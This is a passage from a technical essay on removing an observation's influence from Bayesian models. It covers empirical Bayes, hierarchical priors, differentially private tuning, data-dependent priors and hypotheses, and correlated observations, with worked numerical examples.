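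No general fix for cross-validated models seems to have appeared since. Suriyakumar and Wilson hoped that one would come from the close relation between fast deletion and fast approximations to cross-validation. They also suspected that feature selection and exploratory analysis leak deleted data in the same way, even when the data are deleted exactly from the model itself. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review from May 2026, still describes the limits of machine unlearning as largely unknown, and notes that most of the theory covers models with few parameters and convex training objectives.

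### Lindley's objection

*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) sets out a Bayesian objection to empirical Bayes, which uses the data to pick a prior and then combines that prior with the same data, as if the prior had come first. The result is not a posterior under any joint probability model for the unknowns and the data. It also ignores the uncertainty in the hyperparameter, so its intervals tend to be too narrow. The rerun in the laboratory example is an extreme case, since it leaves no uncertainty about four true values estimated from four noisy readings.

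The usual defence of empirical Bayes comes from I. J. Good, who treated it as an approximation to a model with a further prior over the hyperparameter. The approximation is good when the data determine the hyperparameter precisely, typically because there are many groups, and poor when there are few. Polson and colleagues accept this defence, but argue that computing power is now so plentiful that there is little reason left to use the approximation.

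Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2025), in *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration*, make a more positive case for estimating hyperparameters from the data. They use earlier findings, such as a list of genes that mattered in mice, to decide which genes to include in a model of human colon cancer. Few experts could say in advance how much weight to give such a list, and a badly wrong answer can be worse than ignoring the list. Estimating the weight from the data avoids relying on such a guess. They prove that this approach can find the right variables under weaker conditions than a fully Bayesian analysis needs, though in their examples the practical gains are moderate and the two approaches often agree.

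They also concede that empirical Bayes breaks a basic property of Bayesian updating. Processing the data in two batches should give the same posterior as processing them all at once, but it doesn't when the prior depends on the data. Likelihood division relies on this property because it undoes the last update in such a sequence. Good's defence is therefore weaker for deletion than for estimation. An analyst who only wants reasonable estimates can accept a prior that already used the data, but someone who has promised to delete a record has to address its use in both the prior and the likelihood.

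### When the residue is small

With many groups, one reading has little effect on the hyperparameter estimate. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 readings, one of them 5, and the squares of the other 999 average 2. The estimate of A is 1.023 with the 5 and 1 without it. A reading of 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.405 after likelihood division and 0.400 after a rerun, a difference few users would notice. Even so, anyone with the other 999 readings and the original estimate of A can calculate 1,000 × 2.023 − 1,998 = 25, which is the square of the deleted reading, and so recover its size.

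The residue can also vanish when the number of unknowns stays fixed and the data on them accumulate. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, prove that the empirical Bayes posterior then approaches the posterior from any fixed, well-behaved prior. Their main condition is that no allowed hyperparameter makes the prior density at the true θ infinite. They also require this density to be positive and continuous near the truth, the best hyperparameter to lie inside the allowed range, not on its edge, and the data to rule out distant values of θ quickly enough. If the posteriors with and without the removed observation both approach the same limit, they also approach each other.

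The theorem fails where the hyperparameter can shrink the prior to a spike on the truth. Petrone and colleagues show this with a normal prior for a single unknown mean, in three versions:

- If the analyst fixes the prior's variance and estimates its mean, the posterior behaves well.
- If the analyst fixes the prior's mean and estimates its variance, the estimate can be exactly 0. When the fixed mean happens to be correct, this occurs in about 68% of datasets, however large they are.
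- If the analyst estimates both, the variance is always 0 and the posterior is a spike at the sample mean.

Deletion works worst in the last version. If the laboratory's five readings had all measured one substance, the posterior would be a spike at 0.94. Dividing out the likelihood of the reading of 5 would leave the spike there, while rerunning the model without that reading would move it to −0.075.

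Discrete choices have the same problem. James Scott and James Berger showed in 2010 that when a regression has many candidate predictors, empirical Bayes can estimate the share that matter as exactly 0 or exactly 1. The model is then certain that none of the predictors matter, or that all of them do, and deleting an observation's likelihood can't change that. In the cross-validation example, too, the two estimates get closer as n grows but the posteriors don't, because likelihood division returns a spike at 0 while the rerun returns a continuous distribution that gives the point 0 no probability.

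Rizzelli and colleagues extend the theory to many of these degenerate cases and show which hyperparameter the rule converges to. They also warn that even in well-behaved models, different priors can give quite different posteriors when the dataset is small. Their theorems apply to large samples, so they would not have helped a laboratory with five readings.

### Estimating again after the deletion

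The obvious remedy is to rerun the rule on the retained data. If the likelihood doesn't involve the hyperparameter, the analyst can do this without refitting the whole model:

full-rerun posterior ∝ fixed-choice posterior × p(θ | λ_new) / p(θ | λ_old)

In the example, the laboratory needs only the count and the sum of squares to find the new A, so it could subtract 25 from 27.25 without consulting the other readings.

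This shortcut fails if the old prior was a point mass, because the ratio is undefined wherever the old prior had no probability. Cross-validation also has no such summary to update. With 20 candidate penalties and ten folds, each deletion requires 200 fits, and deleting by division was meant to avoid that sort of refitting.

A perfect rerun, which re-estimates the hyperparameter, can also reveal more about the deleted reading than leaving the hyperparameter alone. Suppose an outsider who has seen none of the readings sees the published estimate of A fall from 4.45 with five readings to 0 with four. The squared readings summed to 27.25 before the deletion and to at most 4 after it, so the deleted reading was between 4.82 and 5.22 in absolute value. This is the differencing attack from the previous section, and re-estimation makes it possible here.

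### A prior over the hyperparameter

A better remedy for many Bayesian models is to treat the hyperparameter as one more unknown, with a prior of its own. This is a hierarchical model, and Lindley himself recommended it, in a 1981 paper with John Deely. The joint posterior is

p(θ, λ | D, r) ∝ p(λ) × p(θ | λ) × p(D | θ, λ) × p(r | θ, λ)

Only the last factor in this product, p(r | θ, λ), depends on r. Dividing by it and rescaling therefore gives exactly p(θ, λ | D), the joint posterior from the retained data.

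Often the analyst has kept only the posterior for θ, averaged over λ. If the likelihood doesn't involve λ, the last factor is p(r | θ), which is constant during the averaging and comes outside the integral:

∫ p(θ, λ | D, r) dλ ∝ p(r | θ) × ∫ p(θ, λ | D) dλ = p(r | θ) × p(θ | D)

Division is then exact on this posterior too, unless λ also appears in the likelihood, as an unknown noise variance would. Averaging over a shared noise variance makes r and D dependent given θ, because the retained data carry information about r's noise variance. The correct divisor is then the conditional likelihood p(r | θ, D).

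In the laboratory example, suppose A is either 0 or 4, with equal prior probability. The five readings favour A = 4 by 969 to 1. The reading of 5 alone favours it by about 9,850 to 1, so dividing that out leaves odds of 10 to 1 in favour of A = 0. Starting again with the other four readings gives the same odds. The estimate for the 0.8 reading falls from 0.64 to 0.06, without any refitting. It doesn't fall to 0, because four readings can't rule out A = 4.

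Rognon-Vael and Rossell prove a related result. Averaging p(θ | λ) over the prior for λ gives a single prior for θ, which the data never change. What the model learns about λ cancels out of the calculation. They object that a hierarchical prior therefore does not really adapt to the data, but this property is desirable when deleting an observation.

Even with this remedy, someone still has to choose the prior over λ. Rizzelli and colleagues note that this prior usually has settings of its own, which analysts may again take from the data. If the laboratory put 4 on the list because the 5 looked large, the prior over λ depends on the data too. David Blei and his collaborators call one recent method "Bayesian empirical Bayes", but according to Polson and colleagues it still estimates the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, so it doesn't allow exact deletion despite its name.

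Another limit is computational. Software often represents the posterior by random draws, and only about one draw in 970 from the full posterior has A = 0. Removing the 5 should raise the probability of A = 0 to 91%, so a sample of 1,000 draws would have to assign nearly all of that probability to one or two draws.

Fast methods for leave-one-out prediction also require a choice between estimating the hyperparameters and averaging over them. Vehtari, Mononen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation approximations for Gaussian latent variable models*, describe a method that removes an observation by dividing its term out of an approximate posterior. They suggest starting with a point estimate of the hyperparameters, then averaging over them and checking whether the predictions improve. When the goal is deletion, averaging is worth doing even if the predictions don't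 improve.

### Differentially private tuning

When the analyst has to commit to a single value, it is possible to limit in advance how much any one person can affect it. Differential privacy is the standard way to do this. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

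A small ε means that nobody can tell much from the output about whether a given person took part. Roughly, δ is the probability that this guarantee fails.

Suppose the analyst chooses λ by such a procedure with δ = 0, fits the model as usual, and later divides out r. The remaining posterior can depend on r only through λ, so the probability of getting any particular posterior differs from its probability under a rerun by a factor of at most e^ε.

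Tuning makes the guarantee harder to achieve because it requires many training runs on the same data. If each run is private with parameter ε and the analyst keeps the best of a fixed number m, the guarantee for the whole search can be as weak as mε. Papernot and Steinke avoid this by drawing the number of runs from a suitable distribution, trying a randomly chosen hyperparameter in each run, and returning only the best result. Earlier work had shown that the whole search is private with parameter 3ε when the number of runs follows a geometric distribution, and they reduce this to 2ε by using a logarithmic distribution.

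If each run has ε = 0.5, that limits the factor to e¹, about 2.7. For a fixed search of 20 such runs, the guaranteed limit could be as high as e¹⁰, about 22,000.

These guarantees apply only if each training run is itself private and the search picks candidates at random. A search that uses earlier results to choose what to try next needs a separate analysis. Papernot and Steinke acknowledge that doubling or tripling ε may be unacceptable to some users. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, raise the same objection and add that training a new model for every candidate is slow. They tune on a random subset of the data and extrapolate the best values to the full dataset. In their experiments, this gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy. Tuning on a subset also suits deletion, because a person outside the subset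 affected the hyperparameter only by adding one to the size of the dataset.

Small datasets remain a problem because the noise must be large enough to hide any one person. Suppose the laboratory treats the number of readings as public, caps each squared reading at 9, and adds random noise to the total before estimating A. One reading can change the total by up to 9, so the standard method for ε = 1 adds noise with an average size of 9, while the squares of the four retained readings add up to only 2.25. With thousands of readings, the noise would hardly matter, but the deleted reading would also have had little effect on A.

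## Priors, hypotheses and model structure chosen after seeing the result

Many modelling choices don't follow a rule. An analyst looks at a plot and adds a term for outliers, widens a prior that seems too confident, or thinks of an explanation that nobody had considered. If the removed observation prompted the choice, the analyst has no formula to rerun on the retained data.

Write φ(D, r) for all the choices the analyst made after looking at the retained data D and the removed observation r. Then

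p(θ | D, r) ∝ p(θ | φ(D, r)) × p(D | θ, φ(D, r)) × p(r | θ, φ(D, r))

Dividing out an observation's likelihood can leave its influence in the prior, as it did with hyperparameters, and in the likelihood of the retained data, which depends on the model's structure.

Suppose one of the seven successes in the ten-trial experiment came from a trial with a fresh battery. Because of that success, the analyst decides that flat batteries caused the three failures and discards them, which gives Beta(8, 1). Deleting the fresh-battery success leaves Beta(7, 1), with a mean of 0.875. Without that trial, the analyst would have had no reason to discard the failures, and the other nine trials would have given Beta(7, 4), with a mean of 0.64.

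An outlier term added in response to an observation also retains information about it after the observation is deleted. Suppose an instrument with normal error of variance 1 measures a substance whose true value is known to be 0, and the reading is 5. An error at least that large has a probability of about one in 1.7 million, so the analyst adds an outlier term, under which one reading in ten is a misfire with a standard deviation of 10. The term remains after the analyst deletes the reading, so the model still gives a probability of about 6% to a reading at least that far from 0.

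### Data-dependent choices without intent

Honest analysts make such choices without noticing. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best one, from running a single sensible analysis that would have been different with different data. They think fishing is rare but data-dependent analyses are common.

Two of Gelman and Loken's examples are psychology papers from 2013 on the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. Durante and colleagues compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the rest, and reported that ovulation moved single women towards Barack Obama and married women towards Mitt Romney. The first result is an effect across all women, while the second is a difference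 between single and married women. Beall and Tracy replied to critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But a broad hypothesis about fertility and behaviour fits many statistical comparisons, and the one a researcher picks can seem like the only reasonable option given the data.

This criticism concerns p-values, which depend on what the researchers would have done with other data. A posterior from a fixed model doesn't depend on data that nobody observed, but the full-rerun posterior depends on what the analyst would have done with the retained data alone, so the criticism is relevant to deletion too. Calculating the full-rerun posterior requires φ(D), and we observe only φ(D, r).

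### A hypothesis invented to explain the result

Suppose a model contains two hypotheses, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and both give a certain experimental result a probability of 0.01. The result then occurs. A scientist thinks of a third hypothesis, C, which gives it a probability of 0.9, and adds C to the model with a prior of 0.1, scaling A and B down to 0.45 each. The posterior probability of C is

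(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91

Someone now asks for the result's deletion.

| Stage | A | B | C | Probability of the result on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.50 | 0.50 | absent | 0.010 |
| After the result, with C added | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.819 |
| After likelihood division | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| Full rerun, if nobody would have thought of C | 0.50 | 0.50 | absent | 0.010 |

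Dividing out the likelihood correctly removes the evidence for C, but C stays in the model with its prior probability of 0.1. The model now assigns the deleted result almost ten times the probability it did before the experiment. The residual influence, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite because the posterior from a full rerun gives C zero probability.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe a more concrete case. A food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. Even a careless kitchen would produce this only about three times in 10,000, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. With equal priors on the three hypotheses, contaminated strips are now 3,125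 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

Dividing out all five results returns each hypothesis to a probability of one third. The model then gives five positives a probability of 0.33, whereas her original two hypotheses gave them 0.00016. If she deletes only one of the five results, there may be no residue, because four positive dishes would probably have made her suspect the strips anyway. It is much less clear what she would have thought after two positive dishes.

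### The argument that a proper Bayesian has no residue

A Bayesian could object that these examples break the textbook rule that a reasoner starts with a prior over every hypothesis and changes it only by conditioning on data. On this view, the mistake was the original probability of 0.01, which was calculated without C. If C had been in the model from the start with a prior of 0.1, the result would have had a probability of 0.099 before the experiment, and likelihood division would have restored exactly that number.

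The argument is valid, but it requires a prior that covers every hypothesis anyone will later want to consider and that nobody adjusts after seeing the result. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, hold that a reasoner can't include every possible truth in a prior, even in theory. They cite Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in 1963 that for any computable method of prediction, one can construct a computable sequence that defeats it, by always choosing the outcome to which the method assigns the lower probability. Ray Solomonoff's prior over all computable hypotheses avoids this objection only because it isn't computable.

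John Earman discussed the resulting "problem of new theories" in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). Conditioning can't raise a probability from zero, so a theory missing from the prior can never gain support this way, however well it explains the data. Scientists do adopt new theories, so they must sometimes change their probabilities in another way. Earman distinguished mild cases, where the new theory was always within the range of possibilities but nobody had spelled it out, from radical ones, where the range itself changes. The Bayesian argument is strongest in mild cases like the contaminated test strips, an ordinary possibility that a more careful inspector might have listed before ordering any food.

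### Reserving probability for unstated hypotheses

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose an "open-minded Bayesianism" that includes a catch-all hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true. When someone states a new hypothesis, its prior comes out of the catch-all's probability, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same.

They leave the catch-all's prior indefinite, but suppose for illustration that it starts at 0.2, with A and B at 0.4 each. Moving 0.089 from the catch-all to C leaves the catch-all with 0.111. C's share of the probability on the three stated hypotheses is then 0.089 / 0.889, which is 0.1, as before.

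This gives the Bayesian a better reply. The figure of 0.01 assumed that either A or B was true. The catch-all gives the result no definite probability, so the overall figure could have been anywhere between 0.008 and 0.208, and adding C may only have made part of the catch-all explicit. That is a reasonable defence of the scientist's coherence, but it doesn't help much with deletion, because the result determined which part the scientist made explicit. The catch-all also contained hypotheses under which the result was even rarer, and nobody wrote those down.

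The new hypothesis also gets its prior after the results are known. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that "one cannot unlearn the evidence that has been gathered", but they write that base rates and other objective information can still guide the choice of prior. This is good advice for deletion too. If the manufacturer's records show that one batch of strips in 1,000 is contaminated, the inspector can use 0.001 instead of one third. After deletion, the five results then have a probability of about 0.0012, seven times the original figure instead of 2,000 times.

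One version of the proposal lets the scientist choose C's posterior directly and work backwards to a prior. A scientist who now thinks C is as likely as not would get a prior of 0.011. Likelihood division would return C to 0.011, but the scientist calculated that prior from the result being deleted. The model would then give the result a probability of 0.02, twice the original probability.

After dividing out the result, the analyst can undo the addition of C by dropping it and rescaling A and B from 0.45 each to 0.5 each. This gives the same posterior as a full rerun because the old hypotheses keep their ratios. But the analyst has to know that the deleted result prompted C, since dropping C would be wrong if the retained data would have suggested it anyway.

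### Hypotheses that contain the data

A hypothesis invented to fit the data can distort inference even if its prior is small. Sterkenburg and de Heide consider a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a new hypothesis tailored to give the tosses so far a probability of 1. After ten tosses with nine heads, the true hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of about 0.039, so a prior of 1/200 is enough to give the tailored hypothesis a posterior above 1/10. They prove that if such hypotheses keep being added, an open-minded Bayesian's predictions may never converge to the true probabilities, even after someone has stated the true hypothesis.

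The greater danger for deletion is that the tailored hypothesis contains a copy of the data. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, the true hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of about 8 in 10¹⁵. Suppose the only other hypothesis is tailored to give that sequence a probability of 1, and has a prior of 1/200. Dividing out all 100 tosses returns the tailored hypothesis's probability to 1/200, so the model still gives the deleted sequence a probability of about 0.005, more than 600 billion times what it should be. Anyone who can read the list of hypotheses can also read the sequence there.

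Sterkenburg and de Heide restore convergence by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and neutralising old evidence. They neutralise it by setting a new hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability the model had assigned to those data. In the example with A, B and C, C would get a likelihood of 0.01 for the old result instead of 0.9, so its probability would stay at 0.1 until new data arrived. This answers the objection that the scientist counts the result twice, once to invent C and again to support it.

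It doesn't remove C, though, and it changes the correct divisor. All three hypotheses now have the same factor of 0.01 for the result, so deleting that factor leaves C at 0.1. An analyst who divided by C's own figure of 0.9 would lower C to about 0.001, far below its prior.

Another way to handle tailored hypotheses is to use a prior that favors simplicity, giving less probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions. *Problem of Old Evidence*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes a "Dr. Bad" whose theory of gravity fits the known evidence as well as Einstein's because he built it to do so. Supporters of simplicity-based priors reply that such a theory needs a long description. This approach works well for the coin. Storing the 100 tosses takes about 47 bits, so a prior that halves with every bit gives the tailored hypothesis a probability of at most about 7 in 10¹⁵. Deleting the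 likelihood would then leave the sequence with at most about twice its proper probability. But the length of a description depends on the language, and an analyst who picks the language after seeing the data can give almost any theory a short description.

### Whether selection changes a posterior

Analysts also use the data to choose which questions to answer, and Bayesians disagree about whether this calls for a correction. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 genes and reports only the one with the largest estimated effect. A classical statistician would correct this estimate, because the largest of 1,000 noisy estimates is probably too large.

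Philip Dawid explained in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994) why a Bayesian with a fixed prior makes no such allowance. The data y completely determine which gene the laboratory selects, S(y). A posterior already conditions on all the data, so knowing which gene the laboratory selected adds nothing:

p(θ | y, S(y)) = p(θ | y)

Dawid recognised that this clashes with intuition. He partly blamed conjugate priors, which build in unreasonable assumptions when a problem has many variables.

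Daniel Yekutieli argued in *Adjusted Bayesian Inference for Selected Parameters* (2012) that the answer depends on how the selection works. Suppose a drug succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal prior probability, and a company publishes only successes. If the company tries many such drugs once each, 80% of the drugs with a published success are good ones, which is what the ordinary posterior says. If it instead takes one drug and repeats the trial until it succeeds, a published success was certain from the start, and the probability that the drug is good should stay at 50%. Yekutieli gets this answer by dividing by the probability of selection:

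p(θ | y, selected) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ) / P(selected | θ)

He concludes that an adjustment is necessary when the parameter stays fixed while the data are redrawn, as in the repeated trial, or when the prior is noninformative.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Dawid's argument requires the analyst to condition on everything with the right likelihood, and the ordinary likelihood of a success is wrong for the repeated trial. The choice of likelihood also determines what to divide by when deleting the observation. The published success contributed a factor of 1 in the repeated trial, so deleting it should leave the probability that the drug is good at 50%. Dividing by the ordinary likelihood would lower it to 20%.

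Neither argument covers a prior that the analyst chose after seeing the result. Dawid's equation assumes a single joint distribution for θ and the data, but choosing the prior from the data rules this out. Yekutieli's adjustment corrects the likelihood for selection, then multiplies it by whatever prior the analyst supplies. Under both approaches, deleting the observation's likelihood leaves the selected prior in place.

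An unadjusted Bayesian analysis relies on the prior to restrain surprising claims. Gelman and Loken discuss a 2011 experiment by Daryl Bem in which participants guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. With a flat prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 50% is over 99%. Gelman and Loken reject the flat prior because earlier attempts to show precognition had been so unsuccessful. If someone chose a favourable prior after reading Bem's result, the prior would no longer restrain the claim, and deleting the result from the model wouldn't restore that restraint.

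Gelman (2014), in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, jokes that he co-wrote "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons" and then spent lots of time worrying about them. The two views are compatible because the earlier paper recommended multilevel models, which can include all the comparisons at once, while the worry is about researchers who analyse only the comparison that stood out to them.

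### Darnieder's adjustment

People often call the use of such priors a "double use of the data". Evans (2007), in *Comment*, objects that this phrase is too loose. For example, calculating a posterior and then finding its peak uses the data twice in some technical sense, but there is nothing wrong with doing so.

William Darnieder gave a precise condition for priors in 2011, which Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017), in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, summarise. Let T be the statistic, meaning any quantity calculated from the data, that the analyst used to choose the prior. The likelihood then has to be conditional on T as well:

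p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ | T) × p(y | θ, T) = p(θ | T) × p(y | θ) / p(T | θ)

The data still count in full, but the part that went into the prior doesn't count again in the likelihood.

The readings in the first section were 2 and 4, each with precision 1. The analyst had planned to use a prior with mean 0 and precision 1 but, after seeing the 4, uses one with mean 4 and precision 2 instead. Combining this prior with both readings gives precision 4 and mean (8 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 3.5, which counts the 4 twice. Here T is the reading of 4, so Darnieder's adjustment divides by its likelihood and gives precision 3 and mean (14 − 4) / 3 = 3.33.

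Deleting the 4 by likelihood division uses exactly the same calculation, so an analyst who wants to count the 4 once and an analyst who wants to remove it get the same distribution. The adjustment therefore removes the double counting but leaves the prior informed by the 4. A full rerun would use only the planned prior and the reading of 2, giving precision 2 and mean 1.

Dividing by the likelihood of the 4 a second time would remove its influence on the new prior if the analyst had arrived at that prior by Bayes' rule. Updating the planned prior on the 4 gives mean 2 and precision 2, and from that prior the two divisions lead back to mean 1. But the analyst drew the prior by eye, with mean 4, so the second division gives mean 3. With a vaguer hand-drawn prior of precision 0.5, the second division would leave a total precision of 0.5, less than the retained reading provides on its own.

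Egidi and colleagues also describe two special cases. If T is sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information in the data about θ, the data-dependent prior is already the posterior and the likelihood adds nothing. If the distribution of T doesn't depend on θ, the adjustment has no effect. The number of observations is usually such a statistic, so an analyst who looks only at the size of the dataset to set a prior learns nothing about θ.

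The adjustment is often hard to calculate, and Darnieder offered no general guidelines for choosing T. Choosing T is even harder when the analyst relied on judgement, because someone who glanced at a plot and felt that the prior looked too narrow can't say which statistic prompted the feeling.

### Data-dependent priors as approximations

Andrew Gelman defended data-dependent priors in 2016 on more practical grounds, and Egidi and colleagues put his argument into mathematical form. He considered an analyst who uses the data to rescale a regression's predictors and then puts informative priors on their coefficients. These priors depend on the data, but they approximate a hierarchical model with a prior over the scale. Good defended empirical Bayes with essentially the same argument, which also applies when the analyst judges the scale by eye.

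For deletion, this defence is mainly useful for identifying the larger model that the analyst should have written down. In the outlier example, that model could give equal prior probability to an instrument that never misfires and one that misfires in a tenth of readings. Likelihood division would then correctly reverse any effect the reading of 5 had on the model's probabilities for misfires.

But the misfire option has to be in the model before the 5 arrives. If the analyst adds it afterwards, it is another invented hypothesis, with a prior of 0.5. Deleting the 5 would then leave a probability of about 3% for a reading at least that far from 0, which is half the earlier figure but still about 50,000 times the probability under the original model.

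### Fixing choices before opening the result

The most reliable remedy is to choose the priors and model structure before anyone sees the result. Deleting the result's likelihood then gives the same posterior as redoing the whole analysis without the result. A common way to do this is preregistration, where researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting the data.

Gelman and Loken support preregistration where new data are easy to collect, but say it would hardly be possible for most of their own work. They often analyse public data on elections and the economy that they already know well, and their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. They suggest exploring one dataset, then testing the findings on another with a fixed plan. Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this with a study of political attitudes and perception. Their first sample showed a large effect, and they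 estimated that a second sample had a better than 99% chance of detecting it. In the second sample, the effect effectively disappeared (p = 0.59).

Splitting the data this way protects only some of the participants who might later withdraw. If the final posterior uses only the second sample, anyone in that sample can be deleted exactly. A person in the first sample has no likelihood factor to divide out of that posterior, but their record may still have influenced the plan.

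A plan can also allow for surprises. Evans recommends choosing checks before seeing the data, both for defects in the model and for conflict between the prior and the data. If the plan also states what to do when a check fails, such as adding an outlier term when any reading is more than four standard deviations from the mean, the judgement becomes a rule that someone can rerun after deleting an observation. The plan still can't cover an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

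### Logging choices

When advance planning isn't possible, an analyst can keep a log of each choice, the alternatives, the data they had seen by then and the reason. To delete an observation later, an analyst searches the log for entries that cite it. The inspector's entry might read "added contaminated strips after five positives out of five", so a later analyst would know to drop that hypothesis when deleting the five results. Later choices may depend on earlier ones, so the analyst has to check those too. If the inspector discarded other test results because she suspected the strips, the analyst has to restore them.

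A log can only contain choices that the analyst noticed making, and Gelman and Loken argue that data-dependent choices often don't feel like choices. It also records what the analyst did after seeing the result but not what they would have done without seeing it. The inspector's entry includes the deleted result, so she has to delete the entry too once she has acted on it.

### Asking someone who hasn't seen the result

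The remaining option is to give the retained data to someone who hasn't seen the removed observation and ask them to choose the priors and structure again. This is closest to a full rerun, and it can catch choices missing from the log. Asking "How likely is it that the test strips were contaminated?" would reveal that somebody had a reason to suspect contamination. It is safer to describe the experiment and ask for a list of possible explanations with a probability for each.

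A new expert also brings a different background. If the first scientist gave C a prior of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.02, the gap might come from the result or from a difference in temperament. It would help to recruit several experts and show the result to a random half. The difference between the two groups' average priors would estimate the result's influence, though with a handful of experts the estimate would be very noisy.

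When a result is famous, there may be nobody qualified to choose a prior who doesn't already know it. For example, anyone qualified to choose a prior for general relativity already knows about Mercury's orbit.

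## Correlated and duplicate observations that still imply the result

Even if an analyst fixes every modelling choice in advance, the retained data can cause two problems when the analyst deletes an observation. If the observation depends on the retained data given the unknowns, the analyst may divide by the wrong factor. Even with the right factor, the retained data may still imply the result.

### The conditional likelihood factor

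Suppose an analyst with a flat prior takes two readings of a quantity θ with the same instrument. Each reading has variance 1, but the instrument drifts slowly, so the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The second reading largely repeats the error of the first, so the pair has a joint precision of 2 / 1.8 = 1.11, compared with 2 for independent readings.

If the readings are 2 and 4, the posterior mean is 3. Deleting the 4 should leave the posterior from the 2 alone, which has precision 1 and mean 2. Dividing the posterior by the plain likelihood of the 4 instead subtracts 1 from the precision of 1.11, leaving 0.11. The mean becomes (1.11 × 3 − 4) / 0.11, which is −6 with unrounded precisions, rather than 2.

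The correct divisor is the conditional likelihood factor, p(r | θ, D), which allows for what the first reading already showed about the shared error. Given θ and the reading of 2, the other reading is normal with

mean = θ + 0.8 × (2 − θ) = 0.2θ + 1.6

variance = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

As a function of θ, this factor has precision 0.2² / 0.36 = 0.11 and peaks at (4 − 1.6) / 0.2 = 12. Removing it leaves precision 1 and mean 1.11 × 3 − 0.11 × 12 = 2, which is correct.

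Negative correlation causes the opposite error. If the two errors had a correlation of −0.5, the pair would have a precision of 4, and dividing by the plain likelihood would leave 3 instead of 1. (If the fitted model had treated the errors as independent, the plain likelihood would be the factor that went in, and the problem would be the model itself, which the next section covers.)

The factor for an observation also changes as other observations are deleted. Montcho and colleagues require a coherent deletion rule to give the same answer whether two pieces of information are deleted together or one after the other. In the example, deleting the 4 first removes a precision of 0.11, and then deleting the 2, the only reading left, removes 1, for the full 1.11. An analyst who calculated both conditional factors at the start would remove 0.11 twice and be left with a precision of 0.89 and no data.

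### Calculating the factor

The conditional factor is a ratio:

p(r | θ, D) = p(D, r | θ) / p(D | θ)

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2018), in *Efficient leave-one-out cross-validation for Bayesian non-factorized normal and Student-t models*, point out that the denominator often has no formula, because it requires averaging the joint likelihood over every value the removed observation could have had. They derive exact formulas for two families of models. For normal data y with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the conditional distribution of reading i has

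mean = y_i − g_i / c_i

variance = 1 / c_i

where g_i is the i-th entry of Σ⁻¹(y − μ) and c_i is the i-th diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. In the example, c is 2.78 and g is 6.67 − 0.56θ for the reading of 4, which gives the same mean and variance as before.

The formulas need only one matrix inversion for all the observations, whereas the direct method inverts a slightly smaller matrix for each one. If the covariance depends on the unknowns, the analyst has to repeat the inversion for every posterior draw. For Student-t data, which allow more extreme values, the removed observation's conditional distribution has the same mean, but it becomes wider when the retained observations lie far from their expected values.

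Mistakes are common with time series because software often stores one factor per observation, each conditional on the previous observation. Suppose a quantity starts at 0 and rises each day by an unknown amount θ plus noise with variance 1. It reaches 1, then 5, then 6. With a flat prior, the daily rises of 1, 4 and 1 give a posterior for θ with mean 2 and precision 3.

An analyst might delete the level of 5 by dividing by the stored factor for the second day. This leaves precision 2 and mean 1, based on the rises on the first and third days. But the third day's rise was 6 minus the deleted 5, so anyone with the retained levels can solve (1 + 6 − x) / 2 = 1 and recover x = 5.

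A correct deletion doesn't change the posterior for θ. The retained levels rise by a total of 6 over three days, which again gives precision 3 and mean 2. Given the levels on either side, the deleted level is normal with mean 3.5 and variance 0.5 whatever the value of θ, so its conditional factor is constant in θ.

### Retained data that predict the result

In the time series, the levels on either side still predict the deleted one with a standard deviation of 0.71. Data that are independent given θ can also predict a deleted result, because they all provide evidence about θ. Suppose a laboratory takes three independent readings of a quantity, 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and its prior for the quantity has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The table shows what the model predicts for the reading of 7.1 as the laboratory deletes more of the data.

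| Readings in the model | Predicted mean | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 | 6.98 | 1.15 |
| 6.9 and 7.0 | 6.92 | 1.22 |
| 6.9 | 6.83 | 1.41 |
| None | 0 | 10.05 |

Deleting the 7.1 reading gives exactly the retained-data posterior, but the prediction of that reading barely changes. Even someone who knew the true value could predict the reading only to within 1, the size of the instrument's error. Deleting a second reading also changes the prediction little. Deleting the last one restores almost all the uncertainty.

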